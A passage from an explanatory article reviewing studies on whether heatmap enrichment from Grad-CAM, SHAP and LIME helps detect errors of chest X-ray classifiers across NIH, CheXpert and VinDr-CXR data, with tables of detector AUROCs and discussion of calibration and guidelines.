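The enrichment of the transformer's heatmaps rose in some cases and fell in others. Its median across all CheXpert flags was 0.203 higher than at the NIH, but this comparison is misleading because CheXpert has no label for infiltration. About a quarter of the transformer's NIH flags were for infiltration, and their median enrichment was only 0.576, so leaving them out would raise the overall median even if no heatmap changed. Of the six findings that the researchers compared separately, only lung lesions had a statistically significant rise. A monitor that tracks average enrichment could therefore detect a change of hospital without showing whether the predictions had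 become less reliable.

### Adding heatmaps to an error detector

Chapagai and colleagues tested the value of enrichment for individual predictions by fitting two error detectors on half of the NIH test patients. One combined the margin with the mirror-image check, and the other also used enrichment. The table gives the AUROC of each score for separating correct flags from wrong ones.

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Detector without enrichment | Detector with enrichment |
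|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, VinDr-CXR | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, CheXpert | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, VinDr-CXR | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment raised a detector's AUROC for flags by less than 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011. For DenseNet-121 on VinDr-CXR, it lowered AUROC by 0.023, a statistically clear loss. The mirror-image check had already reduced performance somewhat there, since even without enrichment the detector did worse than the margin alone.

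Confidence was a better signal of false alarms than enrichment, though still a modest one. On VinDr-CXR, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest confidence margins reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. The flags with smaller margins still need review, because discarding them would lose about 168 of the 504 correct flags.

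### Why a confident false alarm can look plausible

DenseNet-121 ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so its class activation map adds up to the class score, apart from the bias. A confident false alarm has a high score, so its map must contain strong evidence for the disease somewhere, usually in the chest. If the network mistakes an old scar for a tumour, the scar will be bright in the heatmap, as a real tumour would be. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, and the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags.

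Enrichment still differs from the confidence score. It depends on where the evidence lies, not how much there is, so doubling every value in the map doubles the part of the score above the bias but leaves enrichment unchanged. Among flags, the two measures were almost uncorrelated, but the separate information in enrichment had little to do with whether a flag was correct.

The transformer has no pooling layer of this kind, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps were spread almost evenly over the image. Chapagai and colleagues therefore also used SHAP and LIME. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Enrichment from SHAP and LIME was no better at identifying the transformer's false alarms.

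### The reversal between hospitals

At the NIH, DenseNet-121 flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong after the detector accounted for confidence, so it learned to give them lower scores. In Hanoi, correct flags tended to have more concentrated heatmaps, so the same rule tended to lower the scores of correct flags.

Suppose a detector subtracts one fifth of the enrichment from the confidence. A correct flag has a confidence of 1.00 and an enrichment of 1.8, while a false alarm has 0.95 and 1.4. Confidence alone ranks the correct flag higher. After the subtraction, the correct flag scores 0.64 and the false alarm 0.67, so the detector ranks the false alarm higher.

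The evidence is stronger for the change between hospitals than for the negative relationship at the NIH, where enrichment alone had an AUROC of 0.484 with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. LIME and SHAP also went from chance or below at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi, so the change is not specific to Grad-CAM.

The mix of findings probably explains much of it. For example, a hospital might have 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 for infiltration, all with 1.4. If 40% of each group are correct, enrichment has an AUROC of 0.5. If 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are correct at another hospital, the AUROC rises to 0.80. Enrichment still can't distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones within either group, because every flag in a group has the same value.

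The published counts suggest something similar happened. At both sites, DenseNet-121's heatmaps were much more concentrated for an enlarged heart than for infiltration. In Hanoi the model flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays, but only 58 in the set had that label, so at least 137 of the flags were wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed findings separately, enrichment had a median AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, close to chance.

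Label quality may have contributed too. Some apparent false alarms at the NIH were probably real findings that the reports or the software had missed, so their heatmaps would look like those of correct flags. Another difference is that all of the Hanoi images were taken from back to front, compared with about three fifths of the NIH test images.

Local labels did not clearly improve the monitor for flags. After the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi data, enrichment had a positive weight, as expected, but the gain in AUROC was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance.

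### Missed findings and other limits

Refitting gave better results for missed findings, where the network failed to report a disease that was present. DenseNet-121's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for correct negatives, perhaps because in many misses the network found evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures most of this, but adding enrichment to a locally fitted detector still raised AUROC on CheXpert by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. The NIH detector gave almost none of this benefit, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases.

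Chapagai and colleagues added these refitted analyses after their planned tests and described them as exploratory. They also reduced each heatmap to a single number. Another summary might do better, such as the disagreement between Grad-CAM and LIME, which was large. They did not test heatmap methods designed for transformers, which might also work better for the transformer.

The reversal appeared in only one network, DenseNet-121. Retraining it from another random start could change its heatmaps, as happened with the Alzheimer's networks of Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, and perhaps the size or direction of the effect. The negative result for flags is more secure because it held for both networks at all three sites. No radiologists judged the errors, so the study measures what a monitor could extract from enrichment but not what a person might notice in the picture.

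### Other audits and confidence scores

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, also found plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions. They made 1,528 heatmaps with integrated gradients for three networks on VinDr-CXR. When a network named the wrong disease, the heatmap often highlighted a real abnormality. A radiologist who saw that the marked area was diseased could wrongly accept the label. For one network, the transformer Swin-B, the heatmaps still marked the relevant area for 51.4% of missed findings, which is consistent with the near misses in Chapagai and colleagues' data.

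In contrast, *TrustNet*, a paper on detecting strokes in CT images, found that its heatmaps for false alarms fell on unimportant regions that clinicians could recognise as normal. However, the researchers examined only six randomly chosen images, too few to establish how often this happens.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mamun and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the heatmap lay inside the lungs across whole groups of patients. Chapagai and colleagues report that this share stayed largely stable on external data while calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, got worse. A hospital that monitored only the heatmaps would have missed the decline. Because the result concerns groups, it does not by itself show whether heatmaps can identify individual errors. Heatmaps for everyday photographs can also deteriorate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual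 Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) found that scores on deletion and insertion tests fell by up to 40% for one family of methods.

Other signals besides enrichment have also failed to improve much on simple confidence. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker compared failure-detection methods for medical images in 2022, and Steinmetz and colleagues did so under realistic distribution shifts in 2026. According to Chapagai and colleagues, no confidence score consistently beat simple baselines in these benchmarks. Ademola and Bodhani (2026) reported marginal gains from combining heatmap quality with confidence within one dataset.

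Confidence can also be unreliable, to a degree that varies by disease. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for networks moved from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, another collection of chest X-rays. For a ResNet, the error fell from 0.080 to 0.022 for pneumothorax but rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for fluid around the lungs, a difference that an average over findings would hide. A monitor that only ranks cases can tolerate some miscalibration, but one that sends every prediction below 80% confidence for review will flag too many cases of one disease and too few of another.

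The same study used Grad-CAM to suggest why a DenseNet transferred less well than the ResNet. The DenseNet's heatmaps concentrated on the upper right lung, where pneumothorax caused by medical procedures tended to appear in CheXpert. This hypothesis is reasonable, and a developer could test it, for example by covering that area, but it does not help a clinician decide whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

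### What guidance asks for

FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in 2025, lists explainability as one of six principles for trustworthy AI in health care, alongside fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. Explanations may be useful for other purposes, but the experiments above give little reason to treat a heatmap as evidence of robustness. The 2024 update of CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, covers only what researchers should report about a study. Following it makes a heatmap method easier to assess but does not show that the method catches errors. Chapagai and colleagues followed this checklist in reporting their negative result.

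The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan article. Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption behind that advice under favourable conditions, with heatmaps that plainly marked the wrong place, and most of the harm remained. Ud Din and colleagues concluded more generally that the evidence does not support assuming that any explanation improves safety. They recommended controlled studies of diagnostic accuracy before deployment and trials in real clinics before regulatory approval.

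Chapagai and colleagues recommended that a hospital with few labelled local cases adjust the thresholds and confidence scores before calibrating a heatmap monitor. In their oedema result, DenseNet-121 missed almost every case on CheXpert while still ranking the patients with an AUROC of 0.83, which shows how much a threshold can matter. A hospital cannot simply lower every threshold, because the direction of the error varies. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), networks moved between chest collections typically kept their sensitivity but lost specificity.
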